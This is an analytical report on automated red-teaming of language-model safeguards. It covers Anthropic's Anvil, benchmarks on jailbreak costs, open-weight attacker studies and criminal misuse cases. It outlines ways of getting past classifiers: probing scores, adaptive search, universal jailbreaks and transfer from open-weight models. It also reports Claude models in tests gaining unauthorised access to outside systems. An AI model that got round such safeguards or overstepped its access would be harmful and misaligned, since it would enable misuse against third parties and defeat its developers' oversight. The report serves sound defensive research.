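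Anthropic built Anvil because it has only hours or days to test the safeguards before a release, and human testers were finding less as the safeguards improved. In one bounty programme on the biology classifiers, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Two outside teams of experts spent over 225 hours testing the hacking safeguards of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, sent more than 42,000 requests and found no universal jailbreak.

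When human testers find little, a company can't tell from their results alone whether the safeguards are strong or the test is weak. Anvil later broke the same kinds of safeguard within hours or days, so the human tests had made them look stronger than they were.

### How Anvil works

Anvil grew out of an earlier Anthropic system called Investigator Agent. It runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. In each session, Claude attacks a target model protected by classifiers and revises its approach after each reply. Researchers can give it ideas to start from, but Claude largely decides for itself how to pursue them over many turns. Because the sessions are independent, one that follows a bad idea doesn't hold back the others.

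Anvil also has tools for probing the classifiers' scores. An ordinary user whose request triggers a classifier learns only that the request failed. A score also shows how close it came to passing, so an attacker can tell whether a small change helped. The loss gave the coding agents in *Claudini* a similar advantage. Anthropic can give Anvil these scores because it runs the classifiers, but the public can't see them.

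Anvil's tools for probing scores and exploring complex strategies seem to matter a great deal. Anthropic compared Anvil with its previous best automated red teamer, which could rewind a conversation and try a different continuation but lacked these tools. With similar budgets, Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 hacking tasks, and the older system succeeded on 75.

If Anthropic had relied on the older system, it would have concluded that its safeguards held on 49 of these tasks, but Anvil could break them on at least 43 of those. A safeguard's success in such a test therefore means little without a description of the attacker, and the result can go out of date even if the safeguard stays the same.

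### The biology test

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. In February 2026 it added a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming", due on 1 January 2027. The company said it would build a method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined abilities of the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It planned to judge the outcome in its own report, based on whether its internal findings were more substantial overall than those from the bounties.

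The comparison used the bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anvil attacked the same eight questions against three successive generations of Anthropic's production classifiers, making 24 pairs of question and classifier. In 23 pairs, Anvil's best jailbreak was more severe than the best human one, meaning that it got more harmful information out of the model. In the other pair, the two were equal. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

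Twenty-three wins out of 24 are weaker evidence than 23 independent wins would be, because the same eight questions appear three times and a jailbreak for one generation of classifiers may also work on the next. But the result doesn't depend on a single, unusually weak classifier, which matters because Anthropic was changing its biology safeguards during these months. In August it loosened them for Fable 5, although Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

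The difference in speed is harder to assess because Anvil runs many sessions at once, so a day of its work may represent far more effort than a day of one person's. The better evidence is that Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average after the same number of requests, which means its lead did not come only from making more attempts.

People also spent only 430 hours on one of these bounties, less than a tenth of the time they spent on the earlier bounty for Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody knows how many of the 23 wins would have remained wins if people had worked ten times as long. But the company could not practically wait for that much human work before every release, and Anvil was meant to solve this problem.

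Anthropic also compared universal jailbreaks. People submitted only a few candidates in the latest bounty, and the researchers compared the best two with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe, both on average and in the worst case. The sample is small, but it is more relevant to the danger than the 24 pairs are, because someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions.

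The original goal mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, but the bounties that Anthropic used for the comparison covered only the biological classifiers.

### What people found and Anvil missed

To see whether Anvil attacked in the same ways as people, the researchers sampled attacks from both. They had Claude describe the methods and sort them into 54 groups of similar strategies. Both people and Anvil had used strategies from 30 of these groups, only people had used strategies from 18, and only Anvil had used strategies from 6.

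People therefore had the wider range, with 48 groups to Anvil's 36, but Anvil's attacks had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 shared groups. The groups that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used.

Anvil can reproduce most of the human methods, as 智东西 concludes, but it missed more than a third of them. Those 18 groups may still be harmful despite their low median score, because a median doesn't show how well the best attack in a group works, and an outsider needs only one that works. A developer that repaired only what Anvil found could leave some of these weaknesses open, and the results for GPT-Red point to the same risk.

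The counts are rough. They come from samples, so Anvil may have used some of the 18 strategies in sessions the researchers did not sample. Some of the overlap may also come from ideas researchers gave Anvil at the start, not from strategies it discovered independently. A different judge could also have divided the same attacks into 40 groups or 70.

The gap may also exist because Claude generates much of the material Anthropic uses to train its classifiers. When Claude attacks them, it may overlook some of the same things it overlooked when helping to build them, and people don't share those blind spots. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a more capable Claude might not close the gap, and human red teamers would remain useful even when all their average scores are worse.

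### The hacking test

The target model only had to give harmful information in the biology test, but in the hacking test it had to carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment without triggering a classifier at any step. Anthropic used four sets of hacking tasks, two of them internal. ExploitBench V8 consists of 41 past flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the model has to use each flaw to run code of its own choosing. ExploitGym uses past flaws in open-source software, which the model has to exploit to read a protected marker.

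Anvil got a version of Claude Opus 5 with its safeguards on to complete the great majority of these tasks. The success rate alone understates the safeguards' effect, because Anthropic found that they greatly increased the number of messages Anvil had to send. Without safeguards, most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages. With them, most took between 1,000 and 10,000, and the largest increase was 28-fold. The tasks in ExploitBench, the hardest set, took an average of about 2,800 messages each.

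Extra messages take an attacker time and money, and give the company more chances to notice the attack. More than 84% of Anvil's sessions contained at least five attempts in a row to find the limit of what a classifier would allow. An account that does this for thousands of messages looks very different from an ordinary programmer's. Claude's ratings of its own conversations could detect this pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that since June these ratings have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Anvil was not at risk of losing its account, so its results measure how well the classifiers hold up without that layer of defence.

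Anthropic then compared Anvil with outside experts on 24 pairs of tasks and models, made up of six tasks and four models. The experts tried 22 of the pairs and reported success in 11. Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if the guarded target carried out every step itself, so only two of the experts' results qualified. Anvil succeeded in all 24 pairs, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to reach its first success in each. It also succeeded on the tasks from ExploitBench and a set based on the Firefox browser that the experts had failed to break.

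The strict rule suits Anthropic's purpose, which was to find out whether the target's safeguards could stop the target from doing the work, but a real attacker would not care which model wrote the code. The importance of the nine excluded results depends on what the target contributed to them. If the helper could have completed the attack alone, access to the target made no difference and its safeguards worked. If the target supplied a harmless-looking piece that the helper could not have produced, the two models together were more dangerous than either alone, and a test that counts only the target's own work would miss that danger. Because the counts don't distinguish these cases, 2 successes out of 22 probably understates what the experts could do, while 11 out of 22, which includes the excluded results, may overstate it.

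Anvil's perfect score and the experts' failure to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also measure different things. Each of Anvil's 24 successes was on one task with one model. An attacker who can break the safeguards on every task separately has defeated them in practice, but has to repeat the effort for each success. With a universal jailbreak, later successes would take much less effort.

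### Strengthening a classifier

Besides using Anvil to find weaknesses, Anthropic used it to improve a classifier that protects Claude's hidden reasoning. Competitors could use this reasoning to train their own models, and some users try to write prompts that make Claude reveal it. The researchers prepared math, science and programming tasks, scored how completely each attack exposed the reasoning, and counted a leak as substantial if the score passed a fixed threshold.

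Developers have to compare many versions of a classifier to improve it, but a full Anvil run took about a day. To shorten this, the researchers built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had already worked. Starting from these strategies, Anvil could evaluate a version in three hours, and the versions still came out in the same order of strength. The library holds working methods of attack in a convenient form, so Anthropic has to protect it carefully.

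Anthropic measured progress in three ways. It replayed a fixed collection of attacks, let Anvil adapt its attacks to each version, and tracked how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in real traffic from customers' programs. These are the results for earlier and later versions of the safeguards:

| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
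| Anvil's requests before half the sessions had a substantial leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Anvil's requests before half the sessions had a substantial leak | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Both measures show that the safeguards improved, but by very different amounts. With fixed attacks, the share that got through fell by a factor of almost 80. With an attacker that adapts, the newer classifiers only made a leak take 3.4 times as much work for Opus 5.5 and 3.0 times as much for Fable 5.1, and Anvil could still get half the sessions to leak. The fixed-attack figure measures how well a classifier has learned to recognise old attacks, so a company that reported it alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

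Fable 5.1 was also easier to break than Opus 5.5, both before and after the improvements. Breaking even its later version took only about 1.4 times as many requests as breaking the earlier version of Opus 5.5. Fable is Anthropic's more capable line of models, so again the more capable model was not better protected.

The figures from real traffic are the most valuable because they come from customers' actual use rather than a planned test. Most real attackers are presumably less persistent than Anvil and can't see the classifier's scores, so tripling the work may make many of them fail. Still, a rate of 0% for Fable 5.1 means only that Anthropic detected no successful extraction.

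Anthropic says that the fall in real attacks can't all be due to Anvil, because it made several other improvements to its protection during the same period. It claims only that the safeguards' better results against Anvil correlated with fewer successful real attacks. To learn more about the cause, it could have introduced the new classifier for some customers before others and compared the two groups. The correlation is still useful, because a developer has to choose between versions of a classifier before deploying either, and needs some assurance that the one that does better against the automated attacker will also do better once deployed.

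### How fair the comparison with people is

In the reasoning tests, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many.

That ratio exaggerates the difference, because a first success depends heavily on luck and the two sides used requests differently. If the experts sent 102,200 requests in the little over 27 hours before their first leak, they averaged about one per second. That is far faster than anyone can type, so they must have used programs to send variants in bulk, perhaps because each request cost them almost nothing. Anvil used its requests more thoughtfully, but the experts weren't trying to save requests.

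A steadier measure is Anvil's progress after it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for that first leak. By then it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. Over the whole campaign, Anvil sent about 132,000 requests in about 649 sessions, while the experts sent about 2.04 million requests. In this area Anvil was faster and covered more tasks, but its worst leaks were about as severe as the experts' worst.

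The difference in access is a larger problem for the comparison. Anvil could probe the classifiers' scores, run without risking a ban and use whatever its builders knew about the system. After working with the two government institutes that tested its safeguards, Anthropic concluded that deeper access lets human red teamers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. It had given the institutes several configurations of its models, including completely unprotected ones. Anvil's lead over the bounty hunters would therefore probably shrink if they had the same inside access.

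The older automated red teamer gives a rough idea of how much would remain without the scores. It had no tools for probing them, yet it broke 75 of 124 hacking tasks, or 60%. The outside experts succeeded in half of the pairs they tried by their own count, and in two of 22 by Anthropic's. The tasks and models differed, so the percentages can't be compared closely. But they make it unlikely that the scores explain everything, and an automated attacker with less inside help may already equal or exceed expert teams with a few hundred hours.

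The unequal access hardly matters for Anthropic's own purposes, because a developer wants to find as many weaknesses as possible before release and should use every advantage it has. It matters much more for predicting what outsiders will do, because an outsider with the same Claude model would lack most of these advantages. Anthropic could give human experts Anvil's tools to learn whether Claude or the access made the difference. It could also run Anvil through the ordinary public service, with monitoring and account bans in force, to learn what an outsider could achieve with a copy of Anvil.

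Anthropic also set the goal, built the system, ran the comparison and decided that the system had passed. Its scoring choices could have favoured Anvil, as could the rule about helper models, which removed nine of the experts' 11 successes. But the company's interests were mixed. It gained an early success on its roadmap, but had to announce that an automated attacker could get past the classifiers in its products within a day or two. A company that only wanted to look good would be very unlikely to publish that. Independent biologists could settle much of the doubt by grading a sample of jailbreaks from both sides without knowing which were Anvil's.

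The comparison can't show whether Anvil meets Anthropic's larger aim behind the goal, which was to stay ahead even of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams". Bounty hunters are a poor substitute for such teams, which could work for years, build their own attacker models and keep what they found secret. According to the roadmap, Anthropic can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers, since they keep adapting.

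### Better models make better attackers

Anthropic also tried different Claude models as Anvil's attacker. The more capable the underlying model, the larger the share of attacks that generally succeeded.

This matches the pattern that Panfilov and colleagues found among attackers that relied on their general ability. With GPT-Red and Transluce's small attackers, by contrast, training made up for a lack of general ability or added to it. OpenAI has to retrain its attacker to keep it effective, as GPT-Red's weakening results against GPT-5.6 showed. But Anthropic can improve Anvil by replacing the model inside it, so each new Claude brings a better attacker at little extra cost.

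It also affects which model should do the testing. Once a working version of the successor exists, it is likely to be the strongest attacker available against its own safeguards. A developer that tested only with the older model could release a successor that users could then use to break its own safeguards. This is a risk only if those safeguards don't stop the successor from helping with such attacks.

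Anthropic found a tendency among related models from one company, so the result doesn't show how much one generation adds or which ability matters. A newer Claude may reason better, write better software, or keep track of a longer series of failed attempts. Every attacker was a Claude model attacking other Claude models, so familiarity could have helped. An attacker from another company might gain less from being more capable, or might find weaknesses that no version of Claude would look for.

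The missing number is also needed to judge the classifiers' progress. If newer classifiers triple the requests an attacker needs, but the next Claude needs only a third as many, the defence has gained nothing. Anthropic could measure this by running several generations of Claude against the same classifier and counting the requests each needs to get past it. Until someone does, a claim that a classifier withstands thousands of requests is incomplete unless it names the model that sent them.

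### Safeguards on the attacker model

Anvil is useful only if Claude will carry out attacks, so Anthropic also tested Anvil with safeguards on the attacker model. Those safeguards blocked up to 97% of red-teaming sessions, and 85% of the blocks came at the first request. If the 85% is a share of blocked sessions, as 智东西's wording implies, about 82% of all sessions ended before the attack began.

This may be the study's most encouraging result for developers. Kritz and colleagues pointed out that a model's help with red teaming is easier to get than its help with weapons. On this evidence, safeguards on a recent Claude close much of that gap. They also qualify the finding that stronger models make stronger attackers, because a new Claude gives Anthropic a better attacker immediately but gives outsiders one only if they can first get past its safeguards.

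How far the result extends depends on what triggered the blocks. An attacker model usually has to be told the goal, so its first instructions would mention a dangerous question in biology or an attack on a piece of software. That subject alone may have triggered the classifiers, as it would in any conversation. If so, they would give little protection when the goal is less obviously dangerous, such as getting a model to reveal its reasoning about an ordinary mathematics problem. If they instead detected the attempt to break safeguards, the protection would be broader.

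A 97% block rate would still have let through about 20 of the 649 sessions in the reasoning test. Those sessions would not necessarily have succeeded, and a member of the public whose other 629 sessions triggered safeguards should expect to lose their account. But the figure comes from sessions that Anthropic designed to attack the target. A determined outsider would also try to get past the attacker model's safeguards, and the first-request figure may then fall. The result therefore shows how the safeguards handle a straightforward copy of Anvil, and is only a starting point for estimating how they would handle a skilled opponent.

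The same safeguards also hinder people who test AI systems and computer networks legitimately. In its plans for Fable 5, Anthropic lists penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties among the activities it expects to block, although it accepts that these are part of security professionals' daily work. It says that legitimate cases differ only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that reads a conversation can't check either. Anthropic wants to limit these abilities to people it knows it can trust, and it already exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Such exemptions let honest red teamers use Claude again, but they also make the exempt accounts targets for theft.

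Anthropic avoids the problem internally by running attacker models without these safeguards, which is also risky. Developers normally switch off hacking safeguards when they test a model's abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models in such tests gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An outside partner had built these evaluations, but the cases still show why a company that runs hundreds of unguarded attackers at once needs to isolate them well, and can't rely on telling them they are in a simulation.

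Faced with a 97% block rate, an outsider would most obviously switch to another attacker model, such as an open-weight model that doesn't refuse or a rival company's model with weaker protection. How much Claude's safeguards help in practice depends on how much worse those models are than Claude as attackers, and Anvil's results cover only Claude.

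## What outsiders achieve with models anyone can use

An open-weight model with its refusals removed runs on the user's own hardware, so no company can block requests to it or cut off the user's access. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used only models of this kind as attackers in the campaign that drew 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider could copy nearly all of that setup.

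### A free attacker against Claude

Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen as the attackers, with 32 and 27 billion parameters. They received only the text of each reply, without classifier scores, and had no unguarded copy of the target and no guidance from a human expert. They worked through 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, hacking and child safety.

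In the best method, the attacker tried several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and developed the rest over up to three rounds. The table compares this method with a single persuasive message that the attacker could not revise. An attack counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
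| Adaptive search, hacking requests only | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Single persuasive message, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that drew any reply (both methods) | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The first version of the study, from June 2026, put Opus 4.8 at 11.5% and Fable 5 at 6.1%. It required two of three judges to agree, but one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it received, so in practice an attack needed only one more vote. The new five-judge panel is stricter, but the rate still depends heavily on how many judges must agree. Across both methods, Opus 4.8's rate is 10.4% if one vote is enough and 1.4% if all five judges must agree.

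Franco used the older Qwen3 to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but the newer Qwen3.8 to attack Fable 5.1, so the higher success rate against Fable 5.1 does not show that Anthropic weakened its safeguards. If Qwen3.8 is better at writing attacks, the rate would have risen even against identical safeguards. The change of attacker also makes the study weaker evidence that a successor can be easier to break than its predecessor.

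Franco still regards the single-message result as a real step back, arguing that a better attacker should have gained about equally with both methods, whereas the success rate rose about 18-fold for single messages and less than twofold for adaptive search. But an attacker that gets only one message depends more on how well it writes that message, so a better writer might gain most there. Franco also points out that adaptive search succeeded less often on child-safety requests, falling from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker can't explain. That suggests Anthropic improved the model on that subject, but it is little evidence about the others. Running the newer Qwen against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

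Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search almost disappears when attempts that got no reply are excluded. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better mostly by declining to engage. This matters less to an outsider, who gets no help from a model that returns nothing. If a safeguard caused the empty replies, excluding them also excludes some of that safeguard's successes.

The overall rates are weak evidence about the dangers that developers guard against most heavily. Nearly all the hacking requests failed against both Fable models. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. None of the ten categories is specifically about chemical or biological weapons, and each success was an answer to one request, not a universal jailbreak. The study also did not simulate the filters and monitoring that companies add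 to their products, which would make success rarer.

The attacker cost nothing to run, but Franco had to pay to use the target. After running out of credit during the first attempt, Franco abandoned another campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, has tried to estimate the price of universal jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 fixed attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose the other 500.

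The researchers ran the attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests per subject and continued only if it worked on at least half. An attack counted as universal if it finally worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject. These are the results for July 2026:

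| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested two weeks earlier, also withstood every attack. Ten of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. None were on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects.

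The averages are what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But many of those jailbreaks resemble one another, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find a jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable:

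cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *n* × *r*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of attacks that pass a quick test on eight requests, and *n* is the number of attacks the attacker expects to try before one passes both the quick test and a full test on 103 requests. The factor *r*, which is at least 1, corrects for near-duplicates. If 5% of attacks pass the quick test, testing an attack takes 12.75 attempts on average, compared with 103 without the quick test.

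For biology, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is over $14,200 for both Grok and Gemini, because the random search found none. In the other four subjects, it is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Those costs are still very low, but well above the $24 for hacking with Grok in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement. According to the announcement, $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that drew harmful information in every subject. The technical report's biology result does not support reading this as a universal jailbreak in all five.

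The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would. The bound is the same for every model and subject where the search found no working attack, even though the models' prices differ, so it doesn't show how far above the bound the better models are.

All the figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They cover the charge for using the target model, but not labour or the cost of replacing banned accounts. On the other hand, the automated grader missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people identified in a sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would appear to work on only about 61% and would not count as universal. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

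The largest limitation is that none of the attacks adapts to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. In Franco's tests on Opus 4.8, fixed disguises worked in at most 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts, while adaptive search got answers to 8.5% of requests. Cisco found a similar difference for many of the 15 closed models it tested. When attackers could continue over several turns, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, although it fell for Amazon's three Nova models.

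FAR.AI planned to update the leaderboard as companies released new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers the models of November 2026 and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks their safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%. These gaps are far smaller than the hundredfold difference in FAR.AI's prices, but they do not show that Google has caught up, because breaking the safeguards on one request is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

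Skill still makes a large difference. The expert's choices turned 77% of attacks on Grok into universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% for random choices. There may be too few such experts as the work gets harder. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that in 2024 contestants could break some open Chinese models within minutes and the best-defended closed models usually within about a day. He says models are now substantially more robust and fewer people are both able and willing to attack them. Both changes make a free automated attacker more useful to someone without an expert's skill.

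### Open-weight attackers and substitutes

The safeguards that blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions can't affect an outsider who attacks with Qwen. A developer who learns that people are misusing an open-weight model can't withdraw it, because copies remain in use. Each new open-weight release may also provide a better attacker. Kimi K2.6 had already matched Claude Opus 4.6 at developing attack programs.

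FAR.AI also depended on such models. It used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests and to produce the sample answers it used to build its grading criteria. It had open-weight models rate the requests because closed models often refused. Criminals can also switch to these models when closed ones refuse.

Outsiders can also develop attacks in private on an open-weight model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on frontier systems. When an attack transfers to a closed model, that model's developer sees only the finished attack, not the thousands of failed attempts that might have exposed it. If it doesn't transfer, the attacker has to experiment on the closed model, where monitoring and account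 bans still apply.

For many purposes an outsider can use an open-weight model instead of breaking a closed one. In September 2026 Scale AI put 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks to six models. People wrote the requests using 20 tactics to get a model to cooperate, and the test allowed no follow-up. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer to 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the two that did so least often were below 1%.

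The 44% probably understates what a determined user could get, because the model was tested with whatever refusal training it still had, and a user can remove that training. But a single AI judge counted answers as harmful if they were meant for an attack and specific enough to act on, which doesn't establish that the code would work against a real network.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on it unchanged. Rerunning known attacks on the new model before release would have caught this.

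The more capable these substitutes are, the less an attacker gains by jailbreaking Claude or GPT. BB Arena's benchmark *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* has AI agents look for flaws in 100 simulated web systems. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 22 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a company that usually publishes its models' parameters, solved 21. This suggests that a criminal would gain little by jailbreaking Opus 5 for ordinary web attacks. It does not show that Anthropic's and DeepSeek's best models are equally capable, because the leaders listed did not include Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest models, and refusals may have held some closed models back.

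Oathout and colleagues argue against broad refusals. If a closed model won't explain how a common network tool works, a defender loses help, while an attacker can ask a more permissive model. This argument is strong for knowledge that open-weight models already supply, but it fails for abilities that only the newest closed models have. Criminals have the most reason to attempt jailbreaks to get those abilities.

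### What criminals are known to have done

There is very little public evidence that criminals use one model to jailbreak another. In the better-documented cases, a person does the jailbreaking. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* describes a month-long intrusion in which the attacker wrote prompts to Claude in Spanish. Claude identified the activity as malicious and resisted at first, but the attacker eventually got past its safeguards.

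Once someone has a working jailbreak, others can buy the result. Cato Networks (2026) followed a criminal called Trim, who explained on a Russian forum in March how to get Claude Opus to write malware. By June he was selling an attack platform built on powerful existing models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that the subscription service Kriminal.ai resells jailbroken access to Grok on the open web. Its customers don't need jailbreaking skill or an attacker model.

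Criminals also steal access. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes intruders who took a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account also cuts off the victim, and the criminal can continue with another stolen key. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that finds and takes over models their owners have left exposed. In this case one AI system attacks another, but it takes control of the model's computing resources without having to persuade the model to break its rules.

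Other attackers use an open-weight substitute directly. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Malbear Labs found that a jailbroken DeepSeek agent had spent two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company.

The closest thing to evidence of automated jailbreaking by criminals comes from Bitsight, a security company that studied forums, code repositories and private channels from July 2025 to July 2026. Much of the material was unverified or did not work. But some users had moved beyond fixed prompts to experiment with automatic retries, tests on several models and repeatable jailbreak procedures. These are parts of the loop that researchers use, though Bitsight did not establish that an attacker model was writing and revising the jailbreaks.

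At least one group already runs a similar loop against another kind of defence. Anthropic found a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If the malware was detected, the agents rewrote it and tested it again until it went undetected. An organisation able to build this could presumably use such agents to attack a model's safeguards.

Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic reports between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of copying a model's abilities. The rest involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. This fits the view that stronger safeguards deter or stop criminals, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for less than three months by the end of that period, and Anthropic can report only what it detected. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records discussion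 of alleged jailbreaks of both models within a week of their release, but doesn't confirm that any of them worked.

Automated jailbreaking would also be hard to recognise from outside. An attacker model running on private hardware leaves no record with any AI company, and the target's developer sees only requests that a person or an ordinary program could have sent. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals aren't doing it. It is better evidence that they have seldom needed to, since many have succeeded with handwritten prompts, stolen keys and models that rarely refuse.

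## Whether attack or defence gains more

Criminals are more likely to automate jailbreaking if it becomes cheaper than the methods they already use. Its price depends on how fast safeguards improve and how fast attackers do. The main experiments are hard to compare because they differ in almost everything that affects the price:

| Attacker | Target | Access | Budget | Judge | Kind of harm | Result |
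|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Replies | Up to 90 conversations per request | Two models | General harmful requests | 91% answered for one attacker, 93% for the other |
| Hagendorff and colleagues' four reasoning models | Nine chatbots | Replies | Ten turns per request for each pair | Three models | General harmful requests | 97% answered by at least one target, 3% by Claude Sonnet 4 |
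| Claude Code, used by Gautam and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Replies | 150 five-minute rounds | Three models | General harmful requests | 12% of saved prompts worked again |
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.1 | Practice on the target | Repeated drafts | OpenAI's own scoring | Prompt injection | 84% of scenarios (people: 13%) |
| Anvil | Claude with three generations of classifiers | Replies and classifier scores | 24 to 48 hours | Anthropic's severity scores | Biological weapons | More severe jailbreak than people's in 23 of 24 pairs |
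| Anvil | Four guarded Claude models | Replies and classifier scores | 0.5 to 3.5 hours to first success | Completion of the whole task | Hacking | 24 of 24 pairs |
| Open-weight Qwen3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Replies | Up to three rounds of revision | Five models, of which four must agree (first version of the study: three models, of which two) | Ten general categories | 8.5% answered (first version: 11.5%) |
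| FAR.AI's fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Replies, but no adaptation | 1,500 attacks | An automated grader | Weapons and hacking | No universal jailbreak |

The table leaves out the attack programs that Claude wrote for open-weight models, because they need the target's parameters.

Against recent Claude models, the results depend heavily on access. Anvil could probe the classifiers' scores without risk of losing its account, and it succeeded almost everywhere. Franco had only an outsider's access and got far less from Opus 4.8, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But both also used weaker attackers. Franco's was Qwen3, which is less capable than Claude, and FAR.AI's attacks could not adapt. Access may therefore explain only part of the difference.

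### Each side's advantages

A developer can attack its safeguards before anyone else can reach them, measure how close each attempt came to passing, and use attacker models that never refuse. It can repair a weakness for every user at once. It can also keep searching after release. OpenAI had already used 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, for automated red teaming of GPT-5.6, and planned to run it continuously. The government testers who worked with Anthropic found weaknesses both before and after deployment.

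An attacker needs only one success to get a single harmful answer, but OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so its safeguards can still stop someone who has completed one of them. A universal jailbreak weakens this argument because the same attack may work at every step.

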